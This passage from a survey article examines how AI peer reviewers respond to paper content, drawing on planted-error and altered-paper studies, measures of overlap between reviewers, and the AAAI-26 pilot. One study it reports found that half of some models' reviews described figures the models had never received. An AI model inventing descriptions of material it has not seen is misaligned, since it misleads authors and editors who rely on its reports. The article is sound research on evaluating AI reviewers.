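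Ghosh and colleagues count a weakness as drawing on the appendix if any of its evidence comes from there. Only 14.2% of the weaknesses raised by AI reviewers came from the appendix alone, compared with 4.4% of those raised by humans. Most of the other AI-raised weaknesses that drew on the appendix combined it with the main text, often to look for mismatches between the two. The papers also had unusually long appendices. If a paper has eight to ten pages of main text and at least 15 pages of appendix, a reviewer who gave every page equal attention would spend more than half their time on the appendix. Ghosh and colleagues think the models read roughly this way, whereas people treat the main text as the paper and the rest as support.

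Their own figures do not support their argument that, unlike humans, the models rarely engage with a paper's core idea when they criticise the appendix. Only 1.4% of the models' appendix-related weaknesses concerned the core idea, compared with 1.7% of the human ones. People complained much more about presentation (32.2% against 2.1%), for example when authors had moved an essential explanation to the appendix. The models complained more about methods, results and analysis.

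In one criticism that Ghosh and colleagues reproduce, an AI reviewer points out that an equation in the main text multiplies a term by T, while two parts of the appendix give the term's weight as 1.0. This criticism is specific and the mismatch needs an explanation, but it may be a matter of notation that doesn't affect the results. In another, an AI reviewer says that Appendix A lacks significance tests and asks for repeated runs and confidence intervals. Naming the appendix grounds this criticism in the paper but doesn't make it specific, because without the words "Appendix A" it would apply to a large share of machine-learning papers.

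Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether the criticisms were correct or important, and the location of a problem doesn't determine either. The problem with the wireless patch was in the code, which few reviewers read, but it may have invalidated the paper's main result.

### What a quotation proves

A correct quotation proves that the reviewer had access to the passage. How much more it proves depends on the criticism. In the wireless patch paper, the claimed measurement rate contradicts the delay in the code, and a reader can see this from those two passages alone. To find the contradiction, the reviewer had to work out what the code implied for the claim. This is good evidence that the reviewer understood at least that part of the paper.

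A quotation is much weaker evidence when the criticism is that something is missing. A quoted sentence can't show that the rest of the paper lacks a calibration or a description of the methods. A quotation also proves little when it only introduces a general complaint. If a reviewer could replace the quoted sentence with a similar one from another paper and keep the rest of the criticism, the quotation does little more than identify a place in the text.

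The agents in Kim and colleagues' study had to quote evidence for every criticism, but they still made about twice as many errors as the best human reviewers, who had no such requirement. Quotations do make errors easier to catch, because readers can compare a precise criticism with the manuscript.

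## Whether the review changes when the paper changes

In an altered-paper test, researchers change one thing in a paper, have an AI reviewer review both versions, and compare the reviews. If the change damages a part of the paper that a criticism depends on, the criticism should change too. A template objection would stay the same, because it never depended on that part. The swap test can't show which differences the reviewer responded to, because it compares papers that differ in many ways.

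### Damaging a paper's argument

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, began by defining what makes an empirical paper sound. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is what the paper claims to contribute. A finding is sound only if every conclusion it rests on is sound and the conclusions together are enough to support it. The same rule applies to each conclusion and the results it rests on. They excluded methods because judging a method takes outside knowledge, whereas a careful reader can check the other links from the paper itself.

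Their test set contained 133 accepted papers from machine-learning and language-processing conferences. GPT-4o-mini summarised each paper's goal, listed its empirical findings and ranked them by relevance to that goal. It then traced each finding to its conclusions, and each conclusion to results in the text, tables and captions. Three researchers checked a sample of these extracts and found 77% factually accurate.

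GPT-4o-mini then damaged the argument behind the most important finding, producing a separate version of the paper for each kind of damage:

- To damage a finding, it turned a correlation into a cause, reversed the direction of a cause, or removed a condition that limited the claim.
- To damage a conclusion, it invented an additional result that the experiments had not produced and added it to the conclusion.
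- To damage a result, it weakened or negated the result but kept the conclusion that the authors had drawn from it.

Each change was carried through the relevant passages so that the altered paper still read smoothly. Researchers who checked a sample of the edits judged that 90% made the paper less sound, although they often disagreed with each other about this.

A review may also change for trivial reasons, so Dycke and Gurevych made a second set of versions with harmless edits. These edits switched between active and passive sentences, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes or moved tables and captions. In total, they made 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones.

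One of the papers presents MFT, a training method that raised accuracy by 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini added a claim of "an even greater improvement of 7%" to the paper, which none of its experiments supported. A reviewer who checked the claim would object that the 7% result was missing, but one who asks every author for more datasets could write the same review of both versions.

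Dycke and Gurevych compared three features of the reviews: the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. Suppose a review of the original MFT paper makes ten statements, six of them positive, and gives a score of 6. The review of the damaged version makes the same statements, adds an objection to the 7%, and gives a score of 5. The number of soundness comments rises by one, the positive share falls from 60% to 55%, and the score drops by one.

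They tested twelve AI reviewers. Nine were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models with either a generic prompt or a conference's guidelines. The others were a multi-agent system and two models trained on past reviews. For none of the twelve did damaging edits change any of the three features significantly more than harmless edits did. Dycke and Gurevych ranked the reviewers by

z = |average change after damage − average change after harmless edits| / standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits,

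averaged over the three features. The highest z was 0.13. An artificial reviewer that they had programmed to mention every error and lower its score reached 1.70.

This is good evidence that the damage barely affected the reviews' overall tone and emphasis, but weaker evidence that the AI reviewers never noticed an error, because all three features are totals. If a reviewer objected to the 7% instead of requesting more ablations, the number of soundness comments and the positive share would stay the same.

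The reviews also varied widely, and even after harmless edits, two reviews shared an average of 27% to 57% of their combined statements (their Jaccard index), depending on the AI reviewer. The artificial reviewer's reviews varied much less because they were paraphrases of a single original with a comment added. A real reviewer that reported every error but otherwise varied as much as the others could have had a far lower z.

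*ProReviewer* describes a more direct test on 115 of the damaged papers. An error counts as found if the review mentions it among the weaknesses. Three systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model from 2026, found 15% to 21% of the errors. ProReviewer itself, a much smaller model trained to keep a log of claims and evidence as it reads, found 27%. Two other small models trained on review data found 2% and 5%. Some AI reviewers therefore respond to this kind of damage, but they miss most of it. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its log but left it out of the review.

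### Counting planted errors

AI did far better in a study of clinical-trial reports that Brian and colleagues posted as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026. They extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers read trial reports without knowing that the organisers had planted methodological errors, such as faulty randomisation. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, the 15 language models tested in the new study found between 53% and 96%.

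The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99% of the errors in a second set of papers. These were randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error, chosen to reduce the risk that the models had memorised the material (Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). Two other Anthropic models graded the reviews without being told who had written them. They might favour a model from their own company, but grading against a fixed answer key reduced that risk.

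The comparison with human reviewers is less certain than the scores. If Brian and colleagues asked the models to look for errors, the models had an advantage over reviewers who thought they were writing ordinary reviews. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that the set-up has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where authors must answer every comment.

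Human reviewers do poorly in other planted-error experiments too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites one at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified the planted flaw. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment with trial reports, possibly the 2008 one, in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine errors and nearly a quarter found at most one. Missing a planted error does not necessarily make a review generic, since most of these reviewers presumably read the paper and commented on something else.

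AI reviewers vary widely in how many planted errors they find. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the systems found between 30 and 71 of them.

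A high count of detected errors shows that an AI reviewer responds to the paper only if the reviewer wouldn't have made the same objections to the undamaged version. A reviewer that questions the randomisation in every trial will "find" every randomisation error. Longer reviews also have more chances to mention an error. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off found 66 errors but made 704 comments, about 70 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors with 227 comments. Litvak did not check whether the remaining comments were correct.

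*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) notes that two of the systems it tested report only the five to ten most important problems in a paper. Counting the planted errors these systems catch may therefore understate how useful they are.

All seven errors that no system found in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement on preregistration (a public plan filed before a study begins) and the authors' assurance that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. No AI reviewer asked about either. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) also found that models could not reliably detect omissions when checking trial reports against a standard checklist. A stock question such as "Did you report all your measures?" could have caught the missing assurance. A reviewer who asks this of every psychologist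 is using a template, but the question is useful when the paper doesn't include that information.

### Newer models, easier errors or direct instructions

Dycke and Gurevych's null result and the 96% in Brian and colleagues' study come from different models, errors and measures. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, varied several of these separately. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant numerical error might be percentages that add up to more than 100%.

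Each model worked with two prompts, a single sentence asking for a referee report and a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions for checking the paper. The table shows the share of errors that each model found in a single call, without tools.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
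| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The choice of model made the largest difference to how many errors the review found. GPT-5.5 found about 60% with a short prompt that didn't mention errors, so a capable model can find many errors without being told to look for them. But not all recent models do this well. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 12% with the same prompt.

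Instructions helped the weaker models most. They also changed how Claude Opus 4.7 worked when it ran as an agent. It had tools available with both prompts, but with the short prompt it read each astrophysics paper and replied, finding 28.8% of the errors. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' calculations and found 61.0%.

But instructions can't fully make up for a weak model. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR submissions and left evidence contradicting each error elsewhere in the same paper. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as "accuracy improves with depth" changed to "accuracy degrades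 with depth".

Alharbi also removed the figures from some versions. Half of the reviews of these versions described figures that the models had not received. This is direct evidence that some comments did not depend on the material under review, although a model could have guessed some of the figures' content from the captions and surrounding text.

The difficulty of the errors matters too. Most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found more blatant errors than subtle ones, but the three strongest still found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the models found nearly all of them. The errors in the clinical-trial study may have been relatively easy to find because faulty randomisation is a well-known problem that a model can check for in every trial. A reviewer has to compare particular passages of a paper to notice that its conclusion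 claims slightly more than the results support.

Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review an undamaged copy of every paper. For every system except two small open-weight models, fewer than 9% of objections to the undamaged astrophysics papers were clearly false. The strong systems therefore did not find the planted errors by making many false objections. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt raised the share of false objections for all three models in the table, to between 11.5% and 22.7%. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 67% of the mathematical objections to undamaged machine-learning papers were false.

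OpenReviewer, a small model trained on past reviews, found fewer than 2% of the planted errors in either field. It may have learned what reviews look like without learning to check papers, but its small size could also explain the result.

The recent high scores probably come mainly from better models, and in some studies also from easier errors and direct instructions. Apparently no one has repeated the full test with harmless edits on the models of late 2026. It would show whether their other criticisms stay the same when only the spelling changes.

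### Good papers and weak papers

Unaltered papers also differ in quality, and a reviewer who responds to content should find more problems in a weak paper than in a good one. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five models with human reviewers on 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They kept papers whose reviewers had given similar scores and sorted the papers by those scores into good, borderline and weak.

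To measure how much a review said, they turned each part of it into a graph. A language-processing model picked out the scientific terms, such as methods, tasks, datasets and metrics, and made each one a node. It then drew an edge between two terms if the review related them, for instance by comparing one with the other. The sentence "The authors compare their parser with only one baseline, on the Penn Treebank" might produce three nodes (the parser, the baseline and the dataset) and two edges. The average number of connections per node is

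2 × edges / nodes,

or 1.33 in this example. More nodes mean that the review mentions more scientific content, and more connections mean that it relates those terms to one another more.

GPT-4o's stated weaknesses contained only 5.7% more terms (nodes) for weak papers than for good ones, compared with 50% more for human reviewers. GPT-4o also started lower, with 59% fewer terms than humans in its weaknesses. Li and colleagues found similar patterns for the other four models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

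The comparison favors the human reviewers because the same people wrote the reviews and gave the scores that classed a paper as good or weak, and a reviewer who gives a low score usually has to justify it. Sorting the papers by one group of reviewers' scores and counting the terms in another group's reviews would be fairer. The graph also measures the amount of content in a review, not whether the objections are the same from paper to paper. GPT-4o's reviews could have contained 20 terms for one paper and 21 entirely different ones for another. The result fits Shin and colleagues' finding that models list about the same number of points for every paper, but it doesn't show that the points were templates.

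No study seems to have repeated the graph measure with models from 2026. Evidence from scores and recommendations is mixed. In Alharbi's study, human scores averaged 3.4 for clearly rejected papers and 6.8 for clearly accepted ones, while the two older models' average scores for the text-only versions all fell between 7.0 and 7.2. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5's scores followed the human ones fairly well. Cosmetic rewriting can also raise the scores AI reviewers give a paper.

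In Hamroun's study, the four current models reviewed the 200 published articles before the flaws were added. One recommended major revision or rejection for all of them, and another for only 17.5%. An editor learns nothing about a paper from a recommendation that is the same for every paper, though the accompanying criticisms may still be specific.

Asking for error detection as a separate step may help. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) reports that this step made AI reviews stricter and better at telling papers apart. But stricter reviews do not necessarily catch more errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested the small error detector released with that project, it found fewer than 3% of the errors they had planted.

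## Whether a second AI reviewer finds different problems

Every AI reviewer in the planted-error studies missed some errors. Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it finds problems that the first one missed.

### Overlap between AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers. When both reviewers were AIs running different models, 20.9% of the pairs matched, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for an AI and a human. In another 20.2% of the AI pairs, the criticisms differed but were about the same part of the paper, compared with 8.4% for two humans. The scientists who rated the reviews noticed the repetition, and 28 of their 260 comments on weaknesses were about it.

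By this measure, AI reviewers overlap with each other six times as much as human reviewers do. However, the AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8, and shorter lists raise the share of matching pairs.

A more intuitive measure is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that the other also raises, which is 25.8% for two humans. For two AI reviewers, one can estimate it from the pair rate. If each pair matches with probability p, independently of the others, and the other review has n criticisms, the chance that a criticism has at least one match is

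1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.209 and n = 4.2, this comes to 63%. For humans, with p = 0.034 and n = 8.8, it comes to 26%, almost exactly the measured figure. The AI rate is therefore about two and a half times the human rate. But this measure favours the humans, because each human criticism has about nine chances to match and each AI criticism has only four. If the lists of major problems were equally long, the gap would probably be between the two estimates, perhaps threefold.

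Even that is uncertain, because the human figure could be anywhere from 0% to 7.7%. At 7.7%, the formula gives about 50% for two humans, not far below the 63% for AI reviewers. Before Kim and colleagues corrected for matching errors, the rate for AI pairs was about three and a half times the rate for human pairs (20.7% against 6.0%). AI reviewers very probably overlap more than humans, but the sixfold figure is only a rough estimate.

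The study also gave the AI reviewers little reason to differ. All three had the same prompt, which listed six criteria in order of priority, from validity down to clarity. AI reviewers with different assignments, such as one for the statistics and another for the code, might overlap less.

### What more AI reviewers add

If the 63% estimate is roughly right, a second AI reviewer contributes about one and a half new criticisms out of four.

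Comparing the AI reviews with human reviews answers the question more directly. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three together raised 46.3%. If each of the three had an independent 27.1% chance of raising any given human criticism, together they would have raised 61%. The second and third reviewers added about 19 percentage points instead of 34. Three human reviewers would probably also overlap more than independent reviewers would, because some problems are easier for everyone to find.

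The three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that a human criticised, but they often made a different complaint. They did better on the criticisms that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of these, and three together raised 59.2%.

Some of the gain from a second reviewer may come just from having room for more criticisms. In a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same papers, GPT-5.4 raised 26.6% of the best human criticisms when it could list up to five points (it wrote 3.6 on average) and 42.3% when it could list up to fifteen (it wrote 7.4). Letting one reviewer write more may therefore achieve much of what adding a second would.

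Another option is to run the same system again. Even with the harmless edits in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment, two reviews by one AI reviewer shared only 27% to 57% of their statements, so a rerun produces plenty of new text. The amount depends on the system. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports diversity scores of 0.01 to 0.02 for models trained on past reviews, up to 0.25 for several other designs, 0.31 for its own multi-agent system and 0.43 for human committees.

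If models are trained on past reviews, their own reviews may become even less varied as AI writes more of the training data. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training a model on AI-written reviews made its reviews of the same paper more alike. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models. According to the paper, its embeddings may also reflect style, and more diverse reviews aren't necessarily better.

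### Similar reviews and similar scores

In their controlled test on 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found that the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for AI reviews and 0.811 for human reviews. The difference was 1.47 standard deviations for whole reviews and 1.93 for the weaknesses and questions alone, so similar summaries and praise don't explain it. Gusev reports that *Do AI reviewers converge?* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI reviews were more similar to each other than human reviews were.

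These similarities reflect wording as well as content. Baumann and colleagues' AI reviewers also wrote more uniformly about different papers, which were unlikely to have the same flaws. Some of the extra similarity between reviews of the same paper may come from the same writing habits.

The scores followed the same pattern. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. However, human scores at ICLR are also only weakly correlated with each other. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports that across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, one reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two.

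Newer models seem to agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. Guo asked models to place papers on a percentile scale. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles had a correlation of 0.44 with the average score of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human's score. Two OpenAI models also had higher correlations than the third human, but all three differences could just about be due to chance.

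Percentiles are more informative here because models use so little of the official scale. The 20 models in Guo's study gave a 2 or a 3 out of 4 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* also found that its three models used a narrower range than people. When nearly every score is one of two numbers, the scores show little about how a reviewer would rank the papers.

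Baumann and colleagues also tested how well real ICLR 2026 scores predicted acceptance, using 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. The average human score was higher for a random accepted paper than for a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. They attribute the gap to AI reviewers sharing the same errors, which averaging can't remove. But only about a fifth of all the reviews were AI-generated, so most of these papers probably had more human scores than AI scores, which would make the human average more reliable. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews they suspected were AI-generated.

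### Differences between models and versions

The choice of the second model matters. Guo had the 20 models, all released between February and November 2026, review the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions with the same form, and sorted the 3,002 weaknesses they listed into categories. Large differences between models are therefore unlikely to come from the papers.

Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards questioned novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, while GPT and Gemini models did so in at most 21%. The Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, the GPT models in 8% to 29%, and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in none. GPT models criticized claims as going beyond the evidence in 50% to 79% of their reviews, and Gemini models in 17% to 33%. A Gemini 4 review could therefore add a check of the mathematics that an Opus 4.8 review would probably lack.

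These figures count kinds of criticism, and two reviewers who both question novelty may be comparing the paper with different earlier work. The figures also don't show which model was right. A model that rarely reports mathematical errors may be missing them, or the others may be reporting errors that don't exist.

A new version of the same model can also review differently. Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's significance in 41% of its reviews, and Opus 5.5 did so in 21%. When a model rewrote their critiques as plain lists, Opus 5.5's lists had a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's had 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and judged 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's to be supported, so false claims don't explain most of the difference in length.

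The verdicts changed even more. On 183 random submissions, Opus 4.6 recommended acceptance for 62% and Opus 5.5 for 10%, and no paper got a better verdict from Opus 5.5. To test whether the newer version was only scoring more harshly, Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques of 79 papers and had each version rate the papers from each set of critiques alone. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered the share rated acceptable by 35 percentage points, averaged across the two raters. Much of the change in verdicts therefore came from the content of the critiques. The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers.

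An overlap figure for one pair of models may not apply to another pair, or to the next versions of the same two models. Kim and colleagues' 20.9% figure comes from three models released in late 2025.

### Overlap in real reviews

Gusev measured whether reviewers at real conferences and journals have begun to repeat each other. The study covers 85,466 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2027, plus papers from NeurIPS, ICML and five journal sources. Gusev compared reviews using the overlap coefficient, which is the share of the shorter review's list that also appears in the other review's list.

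From 2020 to 2025, the average overlap between two ICLR reviews of the same paper was between 8.9% and 10.8%. It rose to 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. Gusev collected the 2026 and 2027 reviews during the discussion phase, so they are comparable in that respect. Overlap also rose at NeurIPS in 2025 (from 8.0% to 9.1%), at ICML in 2026 (from 8.4% to 11.6%) and at the journals of F1000 and PLOS.

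Reviews of a typical ICLR paper still raised mostly different problems in 2027, although the overlap coefficient makes the change from 2026 look large. Two reviews had 0.61 problems in common on average in 2026 and 1.10 in 2027. In 2026, a third review raised 6.12 problems that the first two had missed, compared with 5.46 in 2027. Reviews contained just over seven criticisms in both years, so the share of the third review's criticisms that were new fell from about 85% to 75%.

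The matching model is unlikely to have caused the rise. On a smaller sample, three other models extracted and grouped the criticisms, and all found an increase of 8 to 10 points. Reviews of different papers overlapped by 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027, so the matching model had not started to merge unrelated criticisms.

The embedding similarity between whole reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 0.53 in 2020 to 0.65 in 2026, on a scale where 0 is the typical similarity between reviews of different papers in one area and 1 means identical. It barely changed in 2027, reaching 0.66, although repeated criticisms rose the most that year. Embedding similarity is evidently a poor guide to how often reviewers raise the same problem.

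### How much of the rise comes from AI

Gusev compared pairs of reviews according to whether the MELD detector had flagged them as containing AI-generated or AI-edited text.

| Pair of ICLR reviews | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One flagged | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
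| Both flagged | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |

If overlap had risen in all pairs only as much as in the unflagged ones, total overlap would have increased by 3.7 points. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews. Gusev calls this an accounting split because it doesn't show that AI caused the difference.

The table also pools reviews of different papers. A paper with one glaring flaw will have high overlap whoever reviews it, and such papers may have more flagged reviews. Gusev therefore compared pairs of reviews within each paper that had at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews. Two flagged reviews overlapped 3.0 points more than two unflagged ones in 2024 and 2025, and 4.5 points more in 2026 and 2027. In a regression that also used papers with only three reviews, the gap for 2026 and 2027 was 7.7 points. A similar regression for the journals gave a gap of 5.4 points.

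The matching model might pair criticisms more easily when both are written in the same AI style, even if the problems they describe are no more alike. To test this, Gusev took two human reviews of each of 600 ICLR papers from before 2023. In one condition, a model polished the language and kept every point. In the other, it rewrote each review from an outline of its points. Polishing raised the overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting by 0.9, and neither change was clearly different from zero. A second calculation put the effect of rewriting at 1.5 points. Wording could therefore explain part of the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews, but probably not all of it.

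The detector may instead pick out people who write in a conventional style and raise conventional criticisms, with or without AI. Such people were already reviewing before ChatGPT, so Gusev repeated the comparison on ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, treating the 45% with the highest MELD scores as flagged. The flagged pairs overlapped 3.3 points less than the others in 2020, 1.2 points less in 2021 and 2022, and 0.2 points more in 2023. A high score alone doesn't seem to go with repeated criticisms.

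Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't rule out differences between the reviewers who now use AI and those who don't. A reviewer short of time, for example, may be more likely both to use AI and to mention only the obvious problems.

The detectors give different results for many reviews. Among 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, both flagged 12.2%, MELD alone flagged 24.9% and GigaCheck alone flagged 2.1%. GigaCheck's flags still give a gap of 5.4 points for ICLR in 2026 and 2027, so the result doesn't depend on MELD. People wrote some of the flagged reviews and used AI only to polish them, which probably makes the gap smaller than it would be for reviews that AI wrote in full.

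Unflagged reviews may involve AI too. A text detector can't detect when a reviewer asks a model what is wrong with a paper and then writes up its answers in their own words. Gusev suggests this as one possible reason the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The review form is another possible cause. ICLR's form asked for "weaknesses" in 2026 and "critical weaknesses" in 2027. If the new wording led reviewers to concentrate on the most serious problems, their reviews would overlap more even without AI. Gusev measured the effect of an earlier change to the form but not of this one. The new wording could explain some of the jump at ICLR, but not the higher overlap between flagged reviews of the same paper, because those reviewers all used the same form.

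### What agreement is worth

Repeated criticisms can still be specific to a paper. Gusev's model also judged whether each criticism named something concrete in the paper or could be pasted into a review of most papers in the field. Among the concrete criticisms, overlap still rose from 11.1% in 2026 to 20.6% in 2027, so stock objections don't explain the increase. The test is lenient, because a template that mentions a dataset or a table can pass as concrete.

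For the author, a second report of the same mistake adds little except confidence that the problem is real and deserves attention.

That extra confidence is modest in Kim and colleagues' data. Of the AI criticisms that the scientists judged correct, 26% had not been raised by any human. Of these, 57.6% received the top rating for significance, compared with 63.5% of the correct criticisms that a human had also raised. Agreement between two AI reviewers may justify less confidence than agreement between an AI reviewer and a human, because models trained on similar data can share a misunderstanding. To test this, researchers could compare how often experts reject criticisms that several AI reviewers raised with how often they reject those that only one raised.

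Reviewers can also agree on a problem but disagree on how much it matters. Guo had four models review a paper that had won an award at ICML 2026. All four pointed out the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but they scored the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 out of 4.

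## How authors, editors and AI judges rate AI criticism

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated criticisms one at a time. Most other studies ask authors, editors or a language model to rate a whole review, which takes much less work but makes template objections hard to see. A review with one excellent point and fifteen template objections may get a good rating because of that point.

In an early survey from 2023, Liang and colleagues had 308 researchers try GPT-4 on their own papers. More than half (57.4%) found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% thought it more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers. But some researchers found the comments too vague, and people still make this complaint about newer models. For example, *Artificial Intelligence as a Scientific Copilot in Analytical Chemistry* describes reviewer reports with stock phrases and no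 clear link to the manuscript, though this is an impression rather than a count.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest survey of people who received AI reviews comes from AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed its papers in late 2025. The conference gave each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

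GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check results and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference did not replace any human reviewers with AI.

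Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they had access to, human or AI. They rated their agreement with each statement from −2 to 2. The conference received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews.

Few of the people involved responded. Authors sent in 575 responses about AI reviews, so they rated at most 2.5% of those reviews. The committee's more than 28,000 members sent in 2,759 responses, so at most about one member in ten took part. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, a kind of bias that Biswas and colleagues warn about.

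AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The table shows the five largest advantages and the three criteria on which AI reviews did worse.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews (points) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
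| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

These averages combine ratings from authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 0.5, regardless of who wrote it, AI reviews would average 0.18 points higher even though nobody preferred them. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found that both preferred AI reviews, though committee members did so less strongly. The mix of respondents therefore can't explain the whole result, but it may have changed the size of the differences.

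Only the human reviews came with scores, so authors may also have resented them more. But even authors whose papers were accepted rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Committee members saw the AI reviews as an addition to human ones. Nearly half (46.6%) agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

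### Complaints about the AAAI-26 reviews

Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into themes. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other leading complaints included nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and a shallow understanding of its field. Respondents most often praised the AI reviews for turning criticisms into concrete suggestions for revision.

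A test with planted errors supports the complaint about significance. Biswas and colleagues made 783 damaging changes to papers from the previous year's conference and had a model check whether the reviews identified them. The full system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did best on correctness errors (76.4%) and worst on significance errors (44.8%). The system's significance stage had found 53.3% of the significance errors, so some of its findings were lost before the final review.

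The survey's closest measure of whether a criticism would fit other papers was indirect: a question about whether the review had raised points the respondent had not considered. The AI reviews' advantage of 0.61 points on this question is weak evidence that they offered more than templates. Experienced authors have usually met the stock objections in their field before, but an author can still overlook something that reviewers ask of everyone.

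A review can be both specific and generic, as one author's comment shows. The author praised the AI for questioning how the paper counted the tokens it retained and how it handled the KV cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for reuse. Both points depend on what the paper did. But the author also said the review leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". A reviewer who works through a checklist for every paper will probably raise some template objections, even if other items on the list lead to a real discovery.

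Area chairs and senior committee members were best able to notice repeated objections because they handled batches of papers and could compare the AI reviews. They gave only 129 of the 2,009 responses about AI reviews.

### AI reviews against paid experts

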